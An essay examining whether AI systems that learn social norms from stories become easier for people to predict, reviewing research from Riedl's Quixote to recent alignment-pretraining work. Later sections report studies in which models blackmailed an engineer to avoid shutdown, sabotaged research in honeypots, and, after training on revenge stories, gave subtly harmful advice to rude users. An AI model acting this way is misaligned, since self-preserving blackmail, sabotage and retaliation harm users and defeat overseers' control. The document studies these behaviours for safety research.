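Shared culture can help people understand one another in two ways. Suppose a diner drops his fork and wonders what the waitress will do. He might imagine himself in her position and realize that he would fetch a clean one. Philosophers call this simulation, and McGeer describes it as running one's own mind "offline" to find out what one would think and feel in someone else's situation. Or he might know that waiting staff replace dropped cutlery, and expect her to follow that norm. Both methods lead him to the same prediction, but they rely on different facts about her.

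Simulation works only if she notices what he would notice and cares about what he would care about. Huebner, explaining Zawidzki's argument, remarks that it would be unwise to assume that a stranger's more abstract beliefs and desires resemble one's own without some reason to think the stranger similar. A shared upbringing gives her a reason to think he is similar to her.

A language model had no upbringing of that kind. Someone who has worked with an assistant for ten hours may imagine how tired they would be in its place and expect careless work. The model has no body to tire, but it might still lose track of an instruction from the first hour, for a reason that has no close counterpart in the user's experience. Training on human writing may make some of a model's responses resemble a person's, and simulation may work for those, but a user can't easily tell in advance which ones they are.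 Riedl did not want to require that machines think like people, so his proposal can't rely heavily on simulation.

People can follow the same norms without being alike inside. The philosopher W. V. Quine compared speakers of one language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with the same recognisable outline but quite different twigs inside. McGeer goes further with the example of a squirrel, which people can predict will run up a tree when a dog barks, although it has never learned any norms of rational conduct. It "need only blindly comply" with them. Similarly, people can expect a vending machine to hand over chocolate after payment without supposing that it respects property.

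So the second route looks much more promising for AI. It works only if the observer knows the norm and recognises that it applies, and the machine reliably follows it.

McGeer says that people who learn chess become easier to read as they learn to read other players. That would fill a gap in Riedl's argument by explaining how a machine's understanding of people could make it easier for people to understand. But chess players become readable because they follow the rules. A machine that learned human norms without acting on them would remain hard to read, like a cheat who knows the rules of chess as well as the other players do.

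Getting a machine to follow norms reliably is harder than the vending machine example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that people typically become motivated to enforce the norms they adopt, and that punishment and blame help keep those norms stable. If a waiter is rude, customers complain, and he may become more polite. A user who scolds an AI assistant may improve the rest of that conversation, but the developer has far more control over how the assistant treats the next user.

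Norms also leave much of what people do unpredictable. A diner can predict that the waitress will bring a clean fork, but not what joke she will make when she does. When someone breaks a norm, people need other ways to understand the behavior. If the waitress suddenly throws a tray across the room, the diner may see the wasp on her hand and imagine his own reaction, or he may ask her why she did it. Imagining one's own reaction works poorly when a machine does something equally strange, so the user depends more on the machine's own explanation.

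McGeer argued in earlier work, which Peters quotes, that people adjust their actions to fit what they say about themselves. Someone who announces that she has become a vegetarian, for example, gives herself a reason to refuse meat. Her statement helps others predict her behavior partly because she will try to make it true. A model's statements about itself may lack this advantage, and researchers would have to test whether they guide its later conduct in the same way.

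### Whose norms?

An observer who expects people to comply with a norm has to know what the norm is, and norms differ between groups. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) makes this variation central to its account of how people and machines should behave. The account starts from conventions, which are patterns that people reproduce because of precedent. A norm exists when a large group of strangers approves or disapproves of a behaviour by convention. For example, people in one town may glare at anyone who jumps a queue, largely because people there have always done so. This predictable disapproval makes queuing a norm there. A visitor who expects an orderly line in a town where nobody minds queue-jumping will be mistaken.

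On this theory, what counts as appropriate is often arbitrary, changes over time and depends on the situation. Friends may develop customs, such as taking turns to pay for dinner, that an outsider would not know. Similarly, a writing assistant for a fantasy game should be able to describe some kinds of violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. A user who knew that a chatbot "behaves appropriately" would also need to know what it was for to predict whether it would describe a sword fight.

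Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which they can't state in any standard form. One implicit norm is how close to stand to someone during a conversation. People agree on who is standing too close, but they may not know that they are enforcing a norm. This limits premise 2. Although stories convey norms of honesty and payment quite well, novelists seldom mention how far apart their characters stand.

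The theory also treats human decision-making as working somewhat like a language model. A person making a choice continues the pattern of what someone like them does in a situation like this one. Leibo and colleagues offer this as a useful model and do not claim that it describes how people really are. If it is useful, people and language models could become predictable for similar reasons, because both would be completing patterns learned from a community. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a developer can simply tell a cleaning robot built on a language model to behave as a human janitor would. Anyone who knows janitors could then predict that it will throw away a candy wrapper and set a lost phone aside. But janitors' customs probably differ from place to place, and the robot may not stay in the role.

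Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, measured how often models break the norms of different countries. They separated norms between people, such as how to treat a host, from norms for conversations with an AI, such as not prying into the user's finances. For each norm in NormAd, an existing collection, they created 40 prompts by combining four kinds of request with five scenarios, each with and without the country's name. One language model picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judged whether the response violated them. A response violated a norm between people if it misled the user about that norm or encouraged them to break it.

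| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Norms between people, country named | Norms between person and AI, country not named | Norms between person and AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

All three models violated norms less often for Western countries such as the United States, Britain and Sweden than for Eastern countries such as China and South Korea. When the prompt named the country, Gemini violated norms between people less often, but Claude violated them slightly more often. The models therefore did not reliably adjust to the country named in the prompt.

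The study gives only a rough picture. Cheng and colleagues presented it as a demonstration of their method, had no human experts check the verdicts, and did not examine whether the violations surprised anyone. If the judging model knew Western customs better, it may have misjudged some of the responses involving other customs. All three tested models are also well out of date by December 2026. Still, if current models show a similar pattern, people in Stockholm will tend to find an assistant easier to predict than people in Seoul will.

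People may also expect different manners from an AI than from another person. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people relax some norms, such as returning a favour, when they deal with machines, and that what people want from an AI varies with culture. They suggest that users may expect more deference from an AI than from a person. An AI that copied local human manners perfectly might therefore still not behave as local users expect.

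### A car ordered for eight o'clock

Two norms that Cheng and colleagues take from NormAd show how the same act can be ordinary in one country and puzzling in another. In Sudan, guests should arrive at a gathering on time, or at most five to ten minutes late, out of respect for the host's preparations. In Chile, people may arrive slightly late to social gatherings but should be on time for business meetings. Individuals in both countries no doubt vary.

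Suppose an assistant that has learned the Chilean norm is arranging travel for a user who is invited to dinner at eight o'clock. Her friend's house is twenty minutes away, and the assistant orders a car for eight. A user in Santiago would find this normal, but a user in Khartoum sees that she will arrive ten minutes later than good manners allow. She checks whether the invitation said half past eight and whether the app has misjudged the traffic. She tries imagining herself in the assistant's place, but she would have ordered that car only if she had lost track of the time or did not care about her friend, and neither explains the assistant's choice.

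The next morning, the user in Khartoum has a business meeting at nine, and the assistant gets her there ten minutes early. The user in Santiago would have expected this, but the user in Khartoum had just concluded that the assistant runs late. It has now surprised her twice, although it followed the same norm both times.

After a few weeks, a user may notice that her AI assistant orders cars late for dinners and on time for meetings. She can now predict most of its bookings, but she might conclude that it cares more about her work than about her friends. Then a client invites her to a birthday party. She expects the assistant to order the car on time, because the client matters to her work. It orders the car late, because its timing depends on the type of event, and a birthday party is a social gathering.

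One sentence telling her that the assistant follows Chilean customs would help if she knows those customs. The developer could instead have it follow Sudanese customs for users in Sudan, which would suit her better at home. But when she visits Chilean friends in Santiago, she will not know when to expect the car unless she knows whether the assistant follows her customs or theirs.

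## Learning norms and human wants from stories

Riedl imagines a robot that takes medicine from a pharmacy without paying because its owner asked it to be quick and never mentioned payment. His remedy for such failures assumes that a machine can learn norms, such as paying for goods, from stories and so better infer what people want.

### The pharmacy errand as an experiment

*Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) simulates the errand in a small town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent must bring drugs home. Strong drugs require money and a prescription, while weak ones require only money. Each medical examination has a one in four chance of not producing a prescription. The agent can also steal the money or the drugs.

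Harrison and Riedl expected that an agent rewarded only for obtaining the strong drugs would steal them, since theft takes the fewest actions. They instead rewarded the agent for following a story. They drew a plot graph, a diagram showing which events must come before others and which can't both happen, that allowed 213 versions of the errand, none of which included theft. The agent earned up to 10 points for each event that continued one of these versions, depending on how many versions contained it, and lost 1 point for anything else.

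After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic's examination failed, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. If that failed too, which should happen about once in 16 errands, it bought the weak drugs.

This result shows that a story-based reward can keep an agent honest in a simple world. But Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand, so the result doesn't show that the agent can learn honesty from other people's stories. In remarks that appear in a forum post, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl explained that his system had not learned the lesson "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating its stories. In the simulated town, the agent loses 1 point for a theft, the same as for a wasted step, so it avoids stealing only as long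 as following a story earns more reward.

### How Quixote turns stories into rewards

*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) replaced the hand-drawn graph with stories written by strangers. Its system, Quixote, learned to act out a bank robbery from 60 stories that Riedl and others had collected in 2013 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers described how they thought a robbery would go, using two characters, John the robber and Sally the teller, and simple sentences with one verb each. In one story, John shows Sally his gun and demands the money. She hands it over and calls the police after he leaves, and he is eventually convicted.

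Quixote groups sentences with similar meanings into events. For example, "John showed Sally his gun" and "John pulled out a pistol" might belong to the same event. It discards sentences that fit no group, which removes many errors and oddities. It then works out how the events can be ordered and combined. It generated about 350,000 plots from the 60 stories, most of which contained the same events in a slightly different order.

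The agent also needs to know which of its own actions would carry out each event. Every action in the simulation has a short label in English. Quixote represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers derived from how people use that word in a large body of text, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. It adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence and compares the total with the total for the action's label. The similarity between an event E and an action A is

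sim(E, A) = [cos(e₁, A) + cos(e₂, A) + … + cos(eₙ, A)] / n

Here e₁ to eₙ are the vectors of the event's *n* sentences. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If an event contains three sentences that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 against an action, its similarity to that action is 0.8.

The experimenter chooses a threshold, and Quixote treats any action that scores above it as a match. Quixote then deletes every plot event that has no match. The remaining plots form a trajectory tree, which branches wherever two plots continue differently. The agent keeps track of its place in the tree and earns a reward only by moving on to a next event. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for entering the bank might walk in and out forever.

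An action that advances the plot earns 2 points multiplied by its similarity to the story event, and any other action loses 1 point. An action with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1.6 points. If the agent first has to take one action that doesn't advance the plot, the two together earn 0.6. This scoring lets the agent fill gaps in the story but discourages it from wandering. The agent learns by trial and error over 500,000 practice runs.

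### Six ways to rob a bank

The simulation, Robbery World, contains John, Sally and the police, who can perform 97 different actions between them. The system controls all of these characters. A run ends when John leaves with the money, dies or is arrested. Harrison and Riedl compared two ordinary rewards with four versions of Quixote.

| Source of reward | Plots remaining | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
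| Reaching any ending | No stories used | The police arrive at once and arrest John before he takes anything |
| John leaving with the money | No stories used | John opens the cash register, takes the money and leaves without dealing with anyone |
| Stories, with events matched by hand | Not given | The characters act out one of the plots |
| Stories, threshold 0.8 | 3 | The characters act out a plot in which the police never appear |
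| Stories, threshold 0.7 | 52 | The robbery is much like the one with hand matching |
| Stories, threshold 0.6 | 2,936 | John repeatedly shows Sally his gun |

Quixote misses genuine matches when the threshold is high. At 0.8, it found no action that matched the events involving the police, so those events dropped out of the robbery. Lowering the threshold lets in false matches. At 0.6, Quixote matched events such as "John sees Sally" with whichever actions scored high enough, even though no action in the simulation really corresponds to them. John could then earn rewards for many different events just by showing Sally his gun.

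Harrison and Riedl tested whether the agent's best sequence of actions corresponded to one of the plots used in training, and all four versions of Quixote passed. They conceded that most people would probably find the behaviour at a threshold of 0.6 unnatural, but they didn't ask anyone to judge the runs. The test is also lenient, because the threshold determines which plots the agent has to match. A bank robbery without police passed at 0.8 because Quixote had already deleted the police from the plots.

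So Quixote gives premise 3 limited support. The stories changed what the agent did, since neither agent without stories produced a robbery like the ones people described. But the system learned only one routine, with two named characters, from stories people wrote on request. Georgia Tech described the technique as best for robots with a limited purpose and as "a primitive first step" toward general moral reasoning.

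### What stories leave out and exaggerate

At the 0.7 threshold, Quixote failed to match two events, Sally taking the money from the register and the police arriving. The agent performed both anyway, presumably because John couldn't get the money or be arrested otherwise. Trial and error can therefore recover steps that the storytellers omit, if the task is impossible without them.

An assistant needs to learn courtesies as well as the steps a task physically requires, but trial and error can't teach it most norms. A pharmacist's till works just as well for someone who pushes to the front. If the stories never mention a queue, the agent cannot discover by experiment that it should join one, and it loses points for standing still.

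To teach robots norms, Riedl asked people for typical stories. In a 2016 Science Friday radio interview, *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong*, he observed that people who tell a computer even a very simple story tend to include what *should* happen. In his example, John walks to the bank, stands in line for the teller and withdraws the money. This approach suits a robot with one errand, but for a general assistant, somebody would have to foresee every situation and collect stories about each.

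Riedl also recommended children's stories, which often come with a moral about right and wrong choices. His team had just begun to look at collections of them, and even simple ones were hard for the software of the time to interpret.

Stories also exaggerate. The interviewer, Ira Flatow, objected that a machine watching television would think life was all shooting and robbers. Riedl replied that machine learning picks out the most common patterns in a whole society's fiction, and that antiheroes are a small minority. He also argued against choosing the stories by hand, because this might accidentally reinforce the wrong behaviour.

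An AI learning norms from stories can be misled more easily by heroes' dramatic behavior than by villains, because audiences usually approve when heroes interrupt a wedding or chase someone through an airport, which heroes do much more often than ordinary people. A pattern can be common in fiction but rare or unwelcome in life. Riedl named his system after Don Quixote, who reads tales of medieval knights and adopts their values. The name is slightly awkward, since those tales prepare him badly for the world he lives in. Asking for typical stories would help, but then someone is still choosing which stories the AI learns from.

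### Typical conduct and right conduct

Even a perfectly representative set of stories might only show a machine what people usually do. In Robbery World, for example, sixty people competently described a robbery, and Quixote learned from them to threaten a teller with a gun. Riedl suggested in the radio interview that a system could in theory learn from bad characters too, because they get punished. Quixote could not learn this way from John's arrest, because the arrest earned a reward like the other events in the plot.

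*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) presents a system that distinguishes descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which concern what they ought to do. Cheating, for example, is quite common, but few people would call it permissible. For each behaviour in a given place, the system stores one value for how often people do it and another for whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. After reading "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", it could correctly answer both how often people steal and whether they may.

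The system can also represent disagreement. In one example, a bus driver and a sign allow passengers to eat on the bus, two friends say not to, and a stranger says passengers should. The system gives "optional" and "impermissible" almost equal support, about 0.47 each. A system that only counted people eating on buses couldn't represent this dispute.

Olson and Forbus trained their system on 100 plain statements, half about what people should do and half about what they do, and it correctly answered all 94 questions about them. They also tested it on sentences that state no norm, such as "Karli yelled in the library", which it was supposed to ignore. Stories are harder to learn from because they consist largely of sentences like that one. To learn right conduct from them, a machine has to determine which characters to imitate.

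Riedl wanted machines to imitate protagonists. This rule works for fables and most children's books, but the protagonist of the robbery stories is arguably John, the robber. To apply the rule to crime novels, a machine would first have to recognise which protagonists their authors admire.

### A comic strip with the answers marked

*Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, avoids this difficulty because Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian et al., 2019) collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns, and trained several models on half the sentences to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable.

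The best of these, based on a language model called BERT, classified 90.8% of the remaining sentences correctly, compared with 61.4% without this training. Twenty people scored 81.8%, though the model had the advantage of training on half of the strip's answers. Frazier and colleagues called the result a normative prior, meaning that a system can carry it into new tasks as a starting assumption about which actions are acceptable.

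The training carried over only moderately well to new material. Without further training, the best scores were 74.1% on events from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plots for writers, and 73.1% on summaries of science fiction. Judging from the other statistics Frazier and colleagues report, about three-quarters of the *Plotto* events belonged to the same class, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored about as well. The science fiction score is better evidence, since the more common class there made up only a little over 60%. After some training on the new material, scores rose to 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on science fiction.

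Paid workers provided the answers for these two collections. Frazier and colleagues told them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which has more to do with how typical the behaviour is than with whether it is right. For example, a stranger giving away a kidney would be surprising, but an official taking a bribe might not be.

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used the classifier to steer agents in three text-based worlds. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the shortest route involves beating an informant and shooting the robbers. An agent without the classifier took that route. Two of the agents that were also rewarded based on the classifier's scores almost always did the informant a favour and persuaded the robber to surrender.

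In another world, a post office, the agent lost part of its reward for stamping forms when it helped a customer. Of the three designs that used the classifier, only one helped people often, and it earned about 40% of the highest task score. Whether helping justifies the lower score depends on how urgent the stamping is, which the classifier did not take into account.

The classifier was also sensitive to wording. Al Nahian and colleagues asked online workers to describe each action in three ways, and one set of descriptions led the superhero to mix violent and peaceful methods. On average, the classifier leaned towards "acceptable" for annoying one's teammates and "unacceptable" for walking south. Reversing the classifier's output produces an agent that prefers bad behaviour. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) extended the work to the strip's pictures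 and to identifying the social principle that an action follows or violates.

### Learning from a single story

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) needs only one story per task. An agent converts the story into a set of three-part facts, such as "you, drink, coffee". As the agent explores a text game, it builds a similar set of facts about the game world and earns extra reward whenever a new fact matches one from the story. The method ignores the order of events and can work even if the agent can't perform some of them. For example, one story written by ChatGPT included a cup of coffee that didn't exist in the game, but the agent still followed the other parts.

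In a game about getting ready for work, both agents always won, but the agent without the story left for work in about 7 steps. The agent with the story took about 16 because it did things like showering and eating breakfast first. Peng and colleagues recruited 30 people to compare runs from this game and two others, and more of them thought that the agent with the story showed common sense and knowledge of social norms. In the game about work, 64% preferred it and 9% preferred the other agent. The difference was statistically significant in that game and in one about buying clothes, but not in one about seeing a doctor.

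The same people also chose which run made them understand why the agent acted as it did. The results were close. The agent with the story lost 36% to 45% in the game about work, but won 42% to 33% in the shop and 46% to 38% at the doctor's. Some people found the shorter runs easier to follow. This casts some doubt on the step from premise 3 to Riedl's conclusion, because the agent visibly behaved more like a person without becoming clearly easier to understand. However, the test was small and measured only perceived understanding, since nobody had to predict what either agent would do in a new game.

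### Predicting everyday norms in 2025

All these systems needed someone to supply suitable stories, whereas language models have already been trained on an enormous amount of text and have learned a good deal about ordinary manners from it. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or reading in church.

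In 2023, 555 Americans had rated how appropriate such behaviour was, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated 50 randomly chosen scenarios. Strimling and colleagues then asked language models to estimate the average rating. They put each question to each model five times and averaged its answers. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between an estimate and the human average:

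MAE = (|p₁ − m₁| + |p₂ − m₂| + … + |pₙ − mₙ|) / n

Here *p* is the model's estimate for a scenario, *m* is the average human rating, and *n* is the number of scenarios. If a model estimates 7 and 3 for two scenarios that people rated 6 and 3.5 on average, its error is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Strimling and colleagues calculated each participant's error in the same way, using that person's ratings as the estimates. Because participants could give only whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the models' answers and repeated the comparison.

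| Model | Error | Error, rounded answers | Participants it outperformed | Participants it outperformed, rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison is not quite fair to the people, because the models estimated what others would say while the participants gave their own opinions. Suppose three people rate taking a dog into a bar at 2, 5 and 8. The average is 5, so two of them are 3 points out, even if all three would have guessed the average correctly. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people judge whether something is appropriate, they are mostly reporting a shared norm, so each rating is a kind of estimate. This is partly convincing, but someone who loves dogs can presumably tell that other people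 mind them more. A fair test, which Strimling and colleagues suggest, would be to ask people to guess the average too.

Still, the models' errors were small on a ten-point scale, and GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings. The participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, not how common it was, so the models had learned something about what people approve of. Quixote could not learn this from the robbery stories.

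The models also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. People gave mumbling at the movies an average of 4, but all four models put it below 2. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models applied the word's usual bad associations and failed to account for mumbling being the most considerate way to speak in a cinema. Three of the four also badly underrated reading in church, perhaps because they treated it as reading a novel, while the participants pictured a hymn book. Because the errors overlap, using a second model to check the first will catch fewer of them than if the errors were unrelated.

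All four models overestimated how appropriate people find kissing at the movies (the average human rating was 4.57). This looks like the distortion that Flatow worried about. Strimling and colleagues suspect that books and films show romance in cinemas too often and rarely show that it annoys people nearby. They didn't test this explanation, and the models were also trained on much besides fiction, so the study can't show how much of the models' knowledge came from stories. The models may have learned just as much from etiquette guides and complaints on forums.

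All the ratings were American, and Cheng and colleagues' later results for other countries suggest that models would do less well elsewhere. The scores date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four of those tested, so AI can probably do better now. The scores are enough to support the first half of premise 3, that a machine can learn a great deal about social norms from text, but they don't measure whether a model acts on what it knows.

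### From a norm to one person's wishes

The second half of premise 3, that the machine will better infer what people want, has less support. Sometimes a norm makes the inference easy. Almost everyone who sends a robot to the pharmacy wants it to pay, so a robot that has learned this norm can infer that its owner wants this too. But people who share a norm can still want different things. In the simulated town, Harrison and Riedl decided in advance that strong drugs were better than weak ones. A patient worried about side effects might have disagreed, and the experiment did not require the agent to find out what the patient wanted.

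Americans often rated the same scenario differently. Each scenario had roughly 40 to 50 ratings, and the typical standard error (the uncertainty in an average) was 0.32. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of ratings gives a typical standard deviation of about 2 points on the ten-point scale. A model that predicted every average exactly would therefore often be off by 2 points for a particular person.

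Norms can still help a robot learn what a particular person wants, because they include customs for finding out. Suppose the pharmacist has run out of the prescribed brand and offers a cheaper one. A considerate friend running the errand would phone and ask the patient rather than guess from what most patients prefer. A robot could learn to do the same from a story in which someone makes that call.

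## What training on stories does to today's language models

Language models can predict quite accurately what people consider appropriate, but they may still behave inappropriately, because knowing a norm doesn't guarantee following it. Supporting premise 4 of Riedl's argument, that a system with social knowledge will act more as people expect, therefore requires evidence about how models behave.

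In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers worked as agents in fictional scenarios, and some blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of one model that chose blackmail. The model's goal was to serve American interests, and it had learned from emails that Kyle, the man in charge of decommissioning it, was having an affair. It acknowledged that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but decided that the stakes were high enough to do it.

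### Stories about an AI with good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, traced the problem to a gap in training. The Claude 4 models' safety training had used almost entirely ordinary chats, in which the model only talks. They think that when the model could act on its own, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story about an AI. In a test involving cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 committed sabotage more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

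The researchers therefore tried to change what the model expects of AI characters. They had a language model write stories in which an AI acts in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. One set contained about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These stories described the AI's reasons and inner states, for example as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Many were about awkward conversations with users, and the set was not specifically about blackmail.

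The researchers mixed the stories with documents about the constitution and used the mixture to train a base model, meaning one that had only been through pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of general chats so that it could hold a conversation. They tested it with honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

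Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories account for only part of such improvements. In the experiments with the 12,000 stories, adding the stories to the documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters. They believe showing a psychologically healthy character was important, but any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

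A separate experiment suggests why narrated reasons might help. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists temptations similar to those in the honeypots. Training on correct behaviour alone reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with an added instruction, such as to oppose deception and think carefully about the role of AI agents, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant also resisted temptation in these transcripts, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

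The experiment used chat transcripts, so it doesn't show that stories work better than other material. It does suggest that models learn more from examples of good conduct when the examples include the reasons for it. Quixote, Riedl's early system, learned the order in which events happen in a story but not why the characters act as they do.

Training on chats in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice worked even better. Three million tokens of these chats matched the results of 85 million tokens of rehearsed temptations, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader set of tests. This matters for premise 4 because a model can behave well in situations like those it was trained on and badly elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the rehearsed temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much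 more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

The evidence comes from a developer testing its own models in a limited set of invented scenarios. The stories also differ from the human fiction Riedl had in mind, because they are about AI and were generated by AI to illustrate one company's document.

### Adding good examples and removing bad ones

Ordinary training text contains a great deal about AI, from science fiction to research on its dangers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing makes models behave worse by comparing four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights. Each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, but the material about AI differed between versions.

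The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one misaligned action, which goes against what the developers intend. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the official goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, for each of 2,671 questions and none for the other 1,503.

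| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus about 1% on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus about 1% on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The rate might have fallen from 45% to 9% mainly because the model had read about very similar situations. The fall from 40% to 6% is more impressive, since no documents matched those questions. The bad examples raised the rate only on the questions they matched.

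Adding 1% good examples helped more than removing the writing about AI, which meant discarding about 9% of the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues point out that the good examples often show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it. A model trained on almost no writing about AI has few examples of such decisions to learn from. Riedl had advised against choosing stories by hand, but choosing them worked well here.

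All four versions then received the same further training in conversation and safety. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version with ordinary web text. Surprisingly, the version with bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a fault more easily if the model's earlier training included many examples of it.

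These models were far smaller than today's assistants, and they only chose between two written options. A model that picks the honest option in a quiz might act differently when it has tools and a goal. The honeypots are better evidence of whether a model's actions match its answers.

### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why a model might behave like the AIs it has read about. The paper argues that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character a chat model plays when it talks with users. Shanahan had already described chat models as playing characters.

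On this theory, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The strictest version treats further training as roughly an application of Bayes' rule:

P(character | request, response) ∝ P(response | request, character) × P(character)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model starts out with a 99% probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 1% probability that it is malicious. A careful programmer might write code with an unrequested security hole once in 1,000 times, and a malicious one half the time. One example of such code then raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious to about 83%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would have written it and the probability would stay at 1%.

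Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began expressing a wish to harm people, but did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. They compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They consider the strict Bayesian version of this explanation somewhat too strong for the evidence.

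The theory also explains why stories about AI matter. The Assistant is an AI, so a model draws on descriptions of AI behavior in its training data, and many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are poor role models. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI.

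If the theory is right, it supports Riedl's conclusion. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment rather than from alien drives. People could then predict an assistant's behaviour much as they predict one another's, by asking what sort of person would talk the way it does.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. One view, often illustrated by a tentacled monster in a mask, is that the underlying network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. The opposite view is that the network is a neutral engine that runs a simulation of the Assistant. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences can affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. The researchers gave it an unfinished message in which a *user* flips a coin to decide between a task the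 model likes and one it dislikes. In 88% of completions, the coin flip led to the task the model likes, and in 1% it led to the other.

### One hundred stories of revenge

Kutasov and Tice used stories about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports on assistants trained on stories that contain only people. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another on an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In most of the stories, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the others, the person seeking help suddenly insults the helper, who remains friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

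In each training example, a user asked for a story and the Assistant wrote it, so none of the examples showed the Assistant sabotaging a user. The researchers then had another AI play a user who wanted advice on 12 new problems, in areas such as medicine, finance and home safety. With each fine-tuned model, they ran 720 conversations in which the user stayed polite and 720 in which the user turned rude partway through. A separate model judged whether the advice was harmful.

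GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 0.3% of the conversations with rude users before the training, and in 0.9% after training on polite stories only. When 100 of the 6,000 stories contained sabotage, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. The rate with rude users was higher when 2,000 stories contained sabotage. In one conversation, the Assistant gave sound safety advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but recommended bypassing the breaker after the user sent a rude message.

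A rude user might also get worse advice because the model changes its advice under pressure. Kimi-K2.6 sometimes reversed its safe advice after an insult even without training on sabotage, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of what it had said. The researchers repeated the GPT-4.1 test with fixed user messages, so that the simulated user could not steer the conversation, and found a similar pattern, which suggests that the sabotage stories had an effect of their own.

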